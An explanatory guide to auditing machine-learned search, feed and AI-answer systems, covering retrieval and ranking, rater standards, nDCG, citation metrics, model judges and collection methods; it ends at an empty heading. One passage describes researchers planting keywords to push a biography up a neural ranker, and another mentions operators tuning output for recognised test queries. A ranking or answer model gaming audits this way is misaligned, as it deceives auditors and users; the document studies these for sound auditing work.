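# Auditing and Correcting Machine-Learned Ranking and Answer Systems

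## How ranking and answer systems produce a result, and why the reasons are hard to see

A ranking system, such as a search engine or social media feed, puts items like web pages or posts in order for a query or a user. An answer system writes a reply to a query, usually from documents it has retrieved. One example is Google's AI Overview, which appears above the search results for some queries. Operators, the companies that run these systems and can see their code, logs and models, once wrote most of the rules for ordering results by hand. They now use models trained on examples for much of that work, and a trained model contains no line of code stating why one page came above another. Auditing a ranking or answer system means finding out whether it makes mistakes and, as far as possible, why. Correcting it means changing the bad result without making good ones worse.

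### From a typed query to a ranked list

When someone searches Google for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's advice to website owners, most of the work behind the results has already been done. Google divides its process into crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, programs follow links from known pages to new ones, download them and run any JavaScript to get each page roughly as a browser would display it. In indexing, software analyses the text and images, groups pages with similar content, and picks one page from each group that may appear in results. It also collects signals, which are numbers that the system computes for a page or post and uses to calculate its ranking score. A signal may reflect the page's language or how usable the page is, for example. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl or index a page. If a site owner has blocked the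 crawler, a good page on dandelions will be missing from the results regardless of how the system ranks pages.

When the query arrives, the system may rewrite it by correcting the spelling, adding synonyms, or splitting it into several queries. Google calls the splitting done by its AI features "query fan-out", and its examples of extra searches for the lawn query include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Those two searches call for rather different pages, so what the reader gets depends partly on queries they never typed.

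Next comes retrieval, the stage that picks a small set of candidate documents from a large collection. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, describe the design that nearly all large systems share: a fast, rough method cuts billions of documents to a few hundred or thousand, and a slower, more exact one then puts these in order. A long-established method for the fast stage is BM25, which scores a page by the query words it contains. Each matching word *t* adds

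$$\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

to the score. Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the page, |*D*| is the page's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and IDF is a measure of how rare the word is. The operator sets *k*₁ and *b*. With *k*₁ at 1.2 and a page of average length, a word that occurs once adds 1 times its IDF, and a word that occurs ten times adds only 1.96 times, so repetition soon stops paying. Anyone with the page and the collection's word counts can check such a score by hand.

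BM25 will miss a page that discusses dandelions in turf but never uses the words "lawn" or "weeds". Newer retrieval models address this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A bi-encoder embeds the query and the document separately, so the operator can compute the embeddings of all documents in advance. At query time the system only has to compare lists, typically by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. However, because the model compresses the whole page into numbers before any query arrives, the embedding may lose a detail that matters for one query, such as the fact that a method uses no chemicals.

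A cross-encoder reads the query and a document together as one text and outputs a relevance score for the pair. It can detect that "without chemicals" in the query conflicts with a herbicide advertisement on the page. But it has to run separately for every pair, which makes it impractical for a billion documents. Operators therefore use it for re-ranking, which means reordering results the system has already selected. A re-ranking model cannot recover a page that the retrieval step left out.

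### Learning an order from grades and clicks

To learn a ranking, the operator needs examples of good and bad results. These may come from people paid to grade pages for a query, or from records of what users clicked. For each query and document, software computes the BM25 score, the number of links to the page, how close together the query words appear, and often many other signals. A learning procedure then adjusts a scoring function until its scores agree as closely as possible with the examples. Xu and colleagues describe three ways to measure this agreement. Pointwise methods compare each score with the document's grade, which does unnecessary work because a ranking needs only the right order. Pairwise methods instead penalise the function whenever it scores the worse of two documents higher, and listwise methods judge the whole list at once.

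Human grades and user clicks introduce different errors into a learned ranking. Graders follow instructions and judge results for queries that other people wrote. Clicks come in enormous numbers from the people who wrote the queries, but users tend to click results near the top, so click data partly reflects the previous ranking. A ranking function can also fit its training examples almost perfectly and still put the wrong page first. Operators differ in how much they leave to machine learning, and Google has preferred to keep many signals hand-crafted.

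A feed relies much more on users' behaviour, because it has no query to match. X says its For You feed gathers posts from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform, and ranks them together. A transformer (explained below) uses the user's engagement history to predict how likely they are to engage with each post in various ways. The post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions.

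Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an emoji reaction, and gives post B a 4% chance of each. With equal weights, A ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.08. If a reaction counts five times as much as a like, B ranks higher, by 0.24 to 0.15. Facebook made a change of about this size around 2017. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that the change unintentionally amplified emotional content, and that the company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

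### What happens inside a transformer

Most recent models in these systems, from bi-encoders to the models that write answers, are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, perhaps a few dozen, each of which revises every list. Each layer includes attention heads. For each token, an attention head computes how much to draw from each of the other tokens it has access to, then mixes in their information in those proportions. In the lawn query, a head might carry information from "weeds" to "fix", so that the list for "fix" reflects killing plants rather than repairing a fence.

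A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Its weights, which are unrelated to the weights on likes and reactions above, are set during training and stay the same from one query to the next. A cross-encoder turns its final activations into a relevance score. A language model turns its final activations into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Operators often leave some randomness in this choice, so the same question can produce different replies.

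In an answer system, the language model's input includes retrieved pages as well as the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Google says that its ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages from the Search index, and that the AI feature uses them to write a response with links to supporting pages. Google's *AI features and your website* adds that its models identify more supporting pages while the response is being generated, so a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page. Some text comes from no retrieved page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the citations in generative search engines, cites earlier research in which such engines consistently gave users information from the model's training, without a live web search.

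### Secrecy, complexity and change

Operators keep many of their rules secret, both for commercial reasons and because they fear that people who knew the rules would game them. Google's *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works* cites a responsibility to protect the integrity of its results. Secrecy is the only obstacle that access fully removes. An auditor with access to Facebook's weights in 2017 would have quickly found the factor of five, but might not have foreseen its effects.

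Complexity also hides the reasons for a ranking. If an operator hands over every weight of a transformer, the recipient has billions of numbers but still doesn't know why the herbicide page came first, and neither do the operator's own engineers. X shows how this makes openness less useful. Cen and Alur report that an earlier release of its code let the public learn that X drew half of the posts it showed a user from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere, a rule anyone can understand. X now says that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and that the transformer "does all the heavy lifting". If so, the published code explains less, because more of what decides the order is in the trained weights. Access to those weights helps only by letting an auditor run experiments on the model's internals.

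The third difficulty is that results change over time and differ between users. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) observe in *Auditing Algorithms* that these algorithms change constantly, often silently, and leave no record of what users saw. A search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong, and every account has a different feed. Elon Musk promised in January 2026 that X would publish its latest code every four weeks, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. That would help auditors track changes to the code, but it would not show them what was in one person's feed on a particular past day. Auditors with more access could reconstruct a past result only if the operator had kept dated copies of the model, the index and the user's history. Without those copies, the operator's own staff cannot reconstruct it either.

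### What an audit is

Researchers can study such systems from outside with audit studies, a method older than the systems themselves. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2018) describes audit studies as field experiments used mainly to test for discrimination. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the earliest ones to activist research in the 1940s and 1950s. In the best-known modern example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés under either white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

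Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, applied the idea to Google after a search for her own name brought up an advertisement that falsely suggested she had an arrest record. According to Metaxa and colleagues, she collected the advertisements that Google showed for more than 2,000 real names and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest for names more common among Black people. She could not determine the cause, because two explanations would have produced the same advertisements. Advertisers might have targeted those names on purpose, or Google's software might have picked whichever wording drew more clicks and so passed on the habits of the people clicking.

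Metaxa and colleagues define an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its opaque inner workings and possible external impact. The findings concern the system's aggregate behavior, whereas an ordinary software test passes or fails a single case. The operator need not agree to the audit or even know about it. Cen and Alur use the term more broadly, for any systematic evaluation of a system against criteria fixed beforehand, including operators' evaluations of their own products. An outside auditor is anyone who examines the system but does not operate it, whether a researcher, a journalist, a regulator, or a contractor whom the operator pays.

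### How much an auditor can get at

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the lawn query.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Run the query a thousand times, with variations, and compare results |
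| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as embeddings or output probabilities | Check whether the embedding of a missed page lies far from that of the query |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Change an activation and see whether the order changes |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Read what the operator told its graders about herbicides |

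The first three kinds of access are cumulative, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and outside-the-box access is separate from them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box, so an audit report that claims "white-box access" still has to list what the auditor could access. *AI Forensics* also describes the typical grey-box investigator as a business that deploys another company's model. An operator that rents the language model behind its answer feature is in that position, and can see less of its own system than one might expect.

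Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the finished model. Training data, a training procedure or a model's design can each give rise to many different models, and only queries yield evidence about the one people use. Casper and colleagues argue that the possible inputs are far too many to cover, and that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study its components separately. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not enough in every context, so the two positions are closer than they look. For ranking systems, the point about components seems to us more important, because a bad result may come from the crawl, the rewriting, the retrieval or the re-ranking, and these are very hard to tell apart from outside.

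Cen and Alur also hold that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is plausible for a hiring model that scores whatever file it receives, but much less plausible for a feed, where the auditor has to fake a history as part of the input, or when the operator recognises the test queries and tunes the output for them.

Outside auditors mostly have black-box access, and operators decide whether to grant anything deeper. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that operators are reluctant to do so, and that data and computing power can also limit an audit. But operators have an incomplete view too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that operators' controlled tests miss.

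Auditing and correction follow roughly the same order no matter who does them. The auditor defines what counts as an error, collects results, and grades them against that definition. Someone then traces the bad results to a cause, makes a correction, and tests whether it holds and what else it has affected. An outside auditor can complete the steps through grading using only queries, but can usually only narrow down the cause and must persuade or compel the operator to make the correction. The auditor can then repeat the same queries to see whether the results have changed.

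## Defining an error and measuring it

Whether a ranking is wrong depends on what it is supposed to achieve. Suppose a shop's herbicide page comes first for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". A gardener might object that the product kills the grass as well as the weeds. A gardening charity might object that shops fill the whole first screen, even if each page is helpful. These complaints require different evidence, so the auditor has to choose a standard before collecting any.

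The standard should state what the auditor will grade (a page, a whole list, a sentence in an answer), what counts as bad, and which users and date the audit covers. If the auditor sets the standard later, some of the evidence may already be gone. For example, to check whether a cited page supports an answer, the auditor must save the page when the answer appears, because its owner may rewrite it the next day. An auditor who picks the standard after seeing the data can also find fault with almost any system. If twenty definitions of error each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Operators contest unwelcome findings, as in the dispute over the company Oumi's test of AI Overviews, and a standard fixed in advance gives them less to contest.

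### How Google's raters grade a result

The simplest way to judge a ranking is to label each page as relevant or not relevant to the query. Graded relevance uses a scale with several levels, because a page that half answers the question is better than one about something else.

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) is the current manual for raters, the contractors who grade its search results. It defines two main grades. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its purpose. Needs Met, on a five-step scale from Fails to Meet up to Fully Meets, measures how helpful a result is to people who typed the query. An excellent page can get the lowest Needs Met grade if it answers a different question.

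To grade Needs Met, the rater first works out what people could mean by the query. For "apple" in US English, the dominant meaning is the computer company, the fruit is a common one, and a city of that name is an unlikely one. A very helpful result for any reasonable meaning can earn Highly Meets, but a helpful result for an unlikely meaning earns only Slightly Meets. A page about an overheated pet fails for "hot dog". An egg salad recipe with no nutritional information is a poor result for "is egg salad healthy", even though it matches words in the query.

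Fully Meets applies only when nearly everyone wants the same specific thing, such as a particular website or Julia Child's height. No page could earn it for the lawn query. Raters must check a fact before grading it Fully Meets, and informational pages must also be accurate to earn Highly Meets. Medical and scientific pages must also reflect the established consensus, unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative view.

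An outside auditor can use these rules to judge Google by its own standard, which makes the findings harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. But grades collected under these rules would miss some errors, such as a weather box that had been showing users the previous day's forecast. Google tells raters to assume that interactive results work. It also tells them not to mark down features such as weather boxes for being out of date, because hours or days may pass before a rater sees a result.

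Averaging hides other errors. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google combines the grades from its roughly 16,000 raters, first for each query and then across a sample of queries, into an "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, estimated in court in 2023 that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. If so, a fault confined to a few hundred medical queries could ruin those results and barely change the score. An auditor should therefore report scores separately for the kinds of query where errors do the most harm.

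### Scoring a whole list with nDCG

Users read from the top, so a bad page in first place does more damage than a bad page in tenth. A common measure that takes this into account is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It starts from a sum over the first *k* positions:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{p=1}^{k}\frac{2^{g_p}-1}{\log_2(p+1)}$$

Here *g*ₚ is the grade of the page at position *p*. The top of the fraction is the gain, which rises steeply with the grade so that one excellent page is worth more than two mediocre ones. The bottom is the discount for appearing lower in the ranking. Suppose a rater grades three results for the lawn query from 0 (useless) to 3 (excellent) and gives them 3, 0 and 2, in that order.

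| Position | Grade | Gain | Discount | Gain ÷ discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |

The total is 8.50. The best possible order (3, 2, 0) would give 7 + 3/1.585, or 8.89. Dividing the actual total by the ideal one gives an nDCG of 0.956.

That score looks close to perfect, even though the list has a useless page in second place. If the useless page had come first and the excellent one second, the score would have fallen to 0.665. The scale has no natural pass mark, so an auditor who wants to count some lists as errors has to set a threshold in advance.

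The ideal also depends on which pages the auditor knows about. Suppose retrieval missed a second excellent page. The best possible top three is then 3, 3, 2, worth 12.92, and the same list scores 0.658. An auditor who grades only the pages that appeared will miss this page and score the list too high. To find missing pages, the auditor has to run other searches, for instance by rewording the query or using other search engines.

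### Measuring who gets seen

Auditors need another measure for the charity's complaint, because nDCG does not depend on who published the pages. They can use exposure, which is the attention that a position in the ranking is likely to bring, and add it up for each source or group of sources.

A search about lawn weeds might return four equally helpful pages, with two from shops in the top positions and two from charities below them. If attention falls at the same rate as the nDCG discount, the four positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The shops then get 64% of the exposure and the charities 36%, although each group supplied half the pages. The ranking still has a perfect nDCG of 1. Swapping the two groups in half of all searches would equalize their exposure and leave nDCG unchanged.

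Whether the gap is an error again depends on the standard. One possible standard gives each group exposure in proportion to its number of pages, and another in proportion to how helpful those pages are. The two standards require different exposure when the charities' pages are less helpful. Under the second, the operator could still be at fault if the shops' pages were only slightly better, since a system that always sorts by score would put them on top every time and give them nearly twice the exposure.

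The weights are also an assumption. If users looked only at the first result, the shops would have all the exposure. An operator can replace the assumed weights with logs of what appeared on people's screens, but an outside auditor usually can't, and should show how much the finding changes under other weights.

### Four ways an answer can go wrong

Google added examples for AI Overviews to the September 2025 edition of its rater guidelines but said the overall guidance had not changed, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. A single helpfulness grade doesn't show what went wrong with an answer. An auditor needs to grade separately whether the answer is true, whether its citations support it, whether it is complete, and whether the system should have answered at all.

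To check whether an answer is true, the auditor splits it into atomic claims, which are single statements that someone can check. For example, "Household vinegar damages weeds but not grass" makes a true claim about weeds and a false one about grass. Someone who grades the sentence as a whole has to mark it wrong or add a category for partly correct answers.

A citation supports a claim if the cited page backs the claim, whether or not the claim is true. For example, the claim that vinegar doesn't harm grass is false, but it is fully supported if the answer cites a gardening blog that says so. The true claim that vinegar does harm grass would be unsupported if the answer cited a page on mower blades. A grader can judge support from the answer and the linked page alone, but judging truth requires outside evidence and sometimes an expert.

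Operators can check an answer's claims against the source information the model used, but outside auditors see only the links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* reports that Google's automated evaluations compare claims with both that information and the linked pages.

An answer can be true and well cited and still mislead by leaving something out, as when it recommends a herbicide but doesn't mention keeping pets off the lawn until it dries. To measure completeness, the auditor decides before reading any answers which points a good one must contain, then counts how many appear in each. Google similarly says in its guidelines for web results that comprehensiveness may be critical when a short answer on health or money could mislead.

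Finally, a system can err by answering when it should not or by withholding an answer when it should give one. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google designs its systems to withhold AI answers on topics that lack reliable consensus, such as breaking news with limited coverage. An auditor can mark in advance which queries deserve an answer and count both kinds of mistake. Without that count, an operator could improve the system's accuracy by having it decline hard questions.

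### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the best-known definitions for citation support. Citation recall is the proportion of statements needing verification that are fully supported by their citations. Every statement about the outside world counts as needing verification, even "The Pope is Catholic", and only things like questions to the user are excluded. Citation precision is the proportion of citations that support the statement they accompany.

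Partial support complicates the second definition. A citation that backs only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together back all of it and none does so alone. Suppose an answer about lawns has three sentences:

- "Pull dandelions after rain and reseed the gaps" has two citations, one covering the pulling and the other the reseeding. Together they support it, so both count.
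- "Mow high to shade out seedlings" has one citation, to a page on sharpening blades.
- "Most lawns recover within a month" has none.

Citations fully support one sentence out of three, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations count, so precision is 67%. A system that cited every web page for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. The scores also depend on the unit of text being judged. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement, and an auditor who used atomic claims would get a different recall from the same answer.

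They applied these measures to four systems, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, using 1,450 queries and 34 human graders. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). YouChat's recall of 11.1% lowered the first average considerably, as the other three systems ranged from 58.7% to 68.7%. Usefulness ratings were a poor guide to citation support, since YouChat was rated most useful and Bing Chat, which had the highest precision at 89.5%, was rated least useful.

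These results describe products from February and March 2023 and are not evidence about current ones. An auditor should also report how often each system answers. In this study, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries and the other systems declined almost none, so the four averages cover somewhat different sets of questions.

### When graders disagree

If two careful people give the same answer different grades, either one of them has made a mistake or the standard is unclear. Auditors therefore have at least two people grade a sample independently. The percentage of cases on which the graders agree is a simple measure of consistency, but it can be misleadingly high when errors are rare.

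Suppose two graders each flag 10 out of 100 answers as wrong, and only 4 of those are the same answers. They agree on these 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, which makes 88%. But two people who flagged 10% of answers at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though nothing in the mathematics justifies those boundaries. For graded scales, a version called quadratic weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their distance, so that a 0 against a 3 costs nine times as much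 as a 2 against a 3.

Liu and colleagues had three people grade each of 250 answers and found that pairs agreed more than 82% of the time on every kind of judgement. That is reassuring, but it can't be converted to a kappa without the rate of agreement expected by chance. Low agreement is a reason to rewrite the standard and grade the sample again before going further. If agreement stays low, people may differ about what a good result is.

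### Using a language model as the grader

Human grading is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues found that grading one answer took about four minutes. Auditors and operators increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades results or answers in place of a person.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how closely such judges match people on relevance. *NormasTCU* (2026) compared humans and models on the same Brazilian Portuguese search dataset. Pairs of human graders had weighted kappas between 0.55 and 0.73, while most pairings of a model with a human fell between 0.41 and 0.60 and a few were lower, so models generally agreed with people somewhat less than people agreed with each other. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45 between models and humans, with better agreement when the grades were merged into two classes. *Formalized Information Needs Improve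 Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4.1 reached 0.64 on yes-or-no relevance. The 2026 paper itself found that agreement depended heavily on how the prompt described what the searcher wanted. These figures come from different datasets and versions of kappa, so they can't be used to rank the models.

The case for model judges is stronger when comparing whole systems, because many individual mistakes cancel out in the average. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites work in which replacing human grades with a model's largely preserved the order of competing search systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or more. Kendall's tau compares two orderings, and 0.8 means that, leaving ties aside, 90% of pairs of systems are in the same order. The same paper cites evidence that models generally do better than crowd workers. But agreement can depend on the measure.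 *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier results in which model grades gave similar system rankings on nDCG, but not on the proportion of the top ten that was relevant or the proportion of all relevant pages that reached the top ten.

An auditor usually wants to know whether particular results are wrong, and a judge's errors do not cancel out when each result is considered separately. The models in *NormasTCU* tended to grade too generously, and the more generous ones agreed less with the humans. *LLMs as Assessors* also cites the objection that models often miss distinctions in relevance that people make. An audit that uses a generous judge will find too few errors, which benefits the system's operator.

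Adding a second model is a weak safeguard. In *NormasTCU*, models agreed with each other more than humans did, with kappas from 0.63 to 0.91, but this does not show that they were right. The highest kappa came from comparing gpt-5-mini with itself under two different prompts. Models may share mistakes, and a judge closely related to the operator's re-ranking model could approve the re-ranker's errors. It would be better for the model to decide the cases it is confident about and for people to grade the rest, which is the eventual aim of *LLMs as Assessors*. People would still need to check some of the confident cases, since the model can be wrong about those too.

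None of these kappas measures how well a model judges citation support. Judging support requires comparing a claim with a passage, or sometimes with several passages together, and a model that judges relevance well may accept a page merely because it is on the right topic. An auditor who uses a model to judge support should have people grade a sample of the same claims and measure how often the model agrees with them, corrected for chance.

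### Correcting the error rate for an imperfect judge

A judge that makes known kinds of mistakes can still give a good estimate of how often a system errs. The auditor needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which is the proportion of bad answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the proportion of good answers it passes. The auditor measures both by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a calibration sample.

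The judge flags some bad answers correctly and some good answers by mistake, and the flagged rate mixes the two. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. That paper counts correct answers rather than bad ones, so its sensitivity is the specificity here. If a judge flags 9% of answers and has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the estimated true rate of bad answers is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 4.7%.

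The raw figure is almost twice the corrected one because good answers far outnumber bad ones. In 1,000 answers, about 47 are bad, and the judge flags 42 of them. It also flags 5% of the 953 good ones, or about 48 more. More than half of the flags are false, so the auditor should not publish the flagged answers as a list of errors until people have checked them. With this judge, the raw rate overstates the error rate of any system that errs less than a third of the time and understates it for any that errs more.

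The corrected rate remains uncertain even with a large test set. If the auditor estimated specificity from 100 good answers and sensitivity from 100 bad ones, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to roughly 10% for the corrected rate of 4.7%, even with 1,000 test answers. Using 1,000 good answers in the calibration sample narrows the interval to about 2% to 7%. Additional bad answers would help very little, since the uncertainty comes mostly from false alarms on good ones. Lee and colleagues propose grading a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how many answers of each kind to add.

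The correction also assumes that the judge is equally sensitive and specific on the calibration sample and on the answers under test. This assumption can fail when an auditor compares two systems. Suppose both have a true error rate of 4.7%, but the judge passes only 92% of the second system's good answers, perhaps because they are longer. The judge will flag 11.9% of that system's answers, and correcting with the first system's calibration gives an estimated error rate of 8.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing calibration between models by default. Its checklist for reports includes the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. It also notes that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can change which one appears better.

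The formula also treats the human grades as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the graders agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. When kappas between human graders range from 0.55 to 0.73, as in *NormasTCU*, that procedure affects the result, so the auditor should include it in the standard.

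## Collecting results to audit

An auditor can grade only recorded results, and each way of recording them leaves something out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) lists six methods a regulator could use. Two of these, code audits (reading the software) and user surveys, help an auditor decide where to look but produce no results to grade. Code can show what engineers want a system to optimise but rarely the effects of optimising for it, and surveys depend on users' memories.

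The other methods on the list do produce results. In a scraping audit, a program loads pages and copies what they display. A sock-puppet audit does this through fake users with invented habits. Real users supply the results in a crowd-sourced audit. In an API audit, the auditor requests data through an application programming interface (API), which the operator provides for other people's programs. Today the list should also include the operator's logs and the data that EU law requires large platforms to give researchers.

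### Fresh browsers and fake accounts

A program can collect search results by entering a query, such as "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", into a fresh browser and saving the page. A fresh browser has no cookies, search history or logged-in account, so the page shows what the search engine returns to a user with no history at that place and time. A regular user may get different results. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) cites an older study of Google that tested several traits, including age and gender, and found that only location and browsing history significantly changed the results. A fresh browser is nearly useless for auditing a feed, because the system has no history to work from.

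Auditors can use sock puppets, which are fake accounts run by a script, to test how a user's history affects results. A script might have one account watch twenty videos about chemical weedkillers and another watch twenty about hand-weeding, then record what each account sees next. If the accounts match in every other respect, the auditor can attribute a consistent difference to the videos. Ulloa and colleagues mention an audit of YouTube that found personalised results on misinformation topics after fake users had built up a watch history. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that sock puppets are at best a proxy for real users. An auditor can use them to show that a feed will fill up with weedkiller videos under certain conditions, but not to find out how many people meet those conditions.

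### Failed collection in a large search audit

Between February 2020 and May 2021, Ulloa and colleagues ran 15 collections using between 20 and 720 virtual agents. Each agent was a copy of Firefox or Chrome on a rented machine. One browser extension typed queries, scrolled and clicked through the results, and another sent every page to a server. The collections usually covered six search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, Yandex and Baidu), and one round included two more Chinese engines. All agents started each query in the same minute, were meant to finish within four minutes, and started the next query seven minutes after the last. They erased cookies and other stored data between queries.

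In most rounds, over 80% of the agents returned pages, and often nearly all did, but the failures were uneven. In October 2020, 99% of the Firefox agents assigned to Google returned text results but only 30% of the Chrome agents did, and the researchers noticed that Google detected their Chrome agents more often. Yandex displays a captcha, a test meant to keep programs out, after a limited number of searches from one internet address. In the same round, 5% of its Chrome agents and 1% of its Firefox agents returned text results. With 720 agents running at once, the researchers' own server could not keep up, and coverage of Google's image results in Chrome fell to 15%, although 96% of the agents had returned text results minutes before.

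A comparison of the two browsers in the October round would have included nearly all the Firefox agents but only the minority of Chrome agents that got through. Auditors therefore need to report failures separately for each condition, because a good overall figure can hide such a gap. Ulloa and colleagues recommend rotating each agent through the search engines, which sends fewer requests to each engine from one address and spreads the data lost in a machine crash evenly across the engines. However, an agent that changes both engine and query at every step will send the first query only to Google and the second only to Bing. The researchers avoided this by starting one machine on each engine.

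About 4.5% of the data they stored was extra material, such as home pages, cookie notices, captchas and results for queries that an engine had altered. One engine changed "protesta", Spanish for "protest", to "protestant", and Baidu garbled the accented letters in the Portuguese "manifestação". An auditor should therefore store both the query the program typed and the one shown on the results page. Ulloa and colleagues also advise saving the full page, because search engines change their layouts without notice, and a program that extracts only certain parts may then miss them without reporting an error.

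### Results and judgements from real users

Volunteers can install a browser extension that records the results they get in daily use. This is the best evidence an outsider can collect about what people see, because the histories and queries are real. But volunteers have to accept tracking, and people who do may differ from those who don't. They also search for different things at different times, so the auditor can seldom say why two of them got different results. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that researchers had demonstrated the method only on desktop computers, not on phones.

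Users can also audit search results. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which 21 people audited a purpose-built search engine for Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", participants first saw the results of BM25, the word-matching method, and then those of MonoT5, a neural model that re-ranked BM25's top 100. By one researcher's grades, the first list had an nDCG of 0.09 and the second a perfect 1. Participants saw BM25's failures as the limits of a tool that matches words literally. They preferred MonoT5's list but noticed how many of its doctors were European men, which nDCG does not measure.

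In the last task, the researchers planted an error by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of one biography, which raised it from 17th place into MonoT5's top five for the query "Tylenol". Participants knew they were auditing and had only five results to check, but they accepted the list at first and doubted the biography only after the facilitators had prompted them several times. Rezk and colleagues conclude that participants had come to trust the convincing neural ranker and so scrutinized its results less.

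That is plausible, but the workshops can't establish it, because nobody planted an error in BM25's list for comparison. The task also came last in a two-and-a-half-hour session. The result does show that willing people can overlook a manipulated result in a list that looks good. An auditor who relies on users to find errors should plant some known errors and count how many the users catch, which measures their sensitivity just as it does a model judge's.

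### Official interfaces and operators' logs

An API delivers clean data, so the auditor doesn't have to extract results from a web page. But the operator decides which fields the API returns, how many requests it allows and what it costs. The API also bypasses the page that users see. Ulloa and colleagues cite an early study in which search engines' APIs sometimes returned different results from their websites. The difference is greater for feeds, because a list of all posts containing "weedkiller" doesn't show whose feed displayed them or in what order.

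The operator's logs can fill that gap. A good log records which items the system returned to a user, in which positions, at what time and under which version of the model. It also includes queries from people who would never volunteer for a study. But a log usually records what the system sent, which may include results the user never scrolled down to see. If the engineers recorded only the final list, the log won't contain pages that retrieval missed. Operators may also have deleted old entries to save money or protect privacy. An operator's staff should find out what the log omits before they calculate anything from it.

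### Researchers' right to data under Article 40

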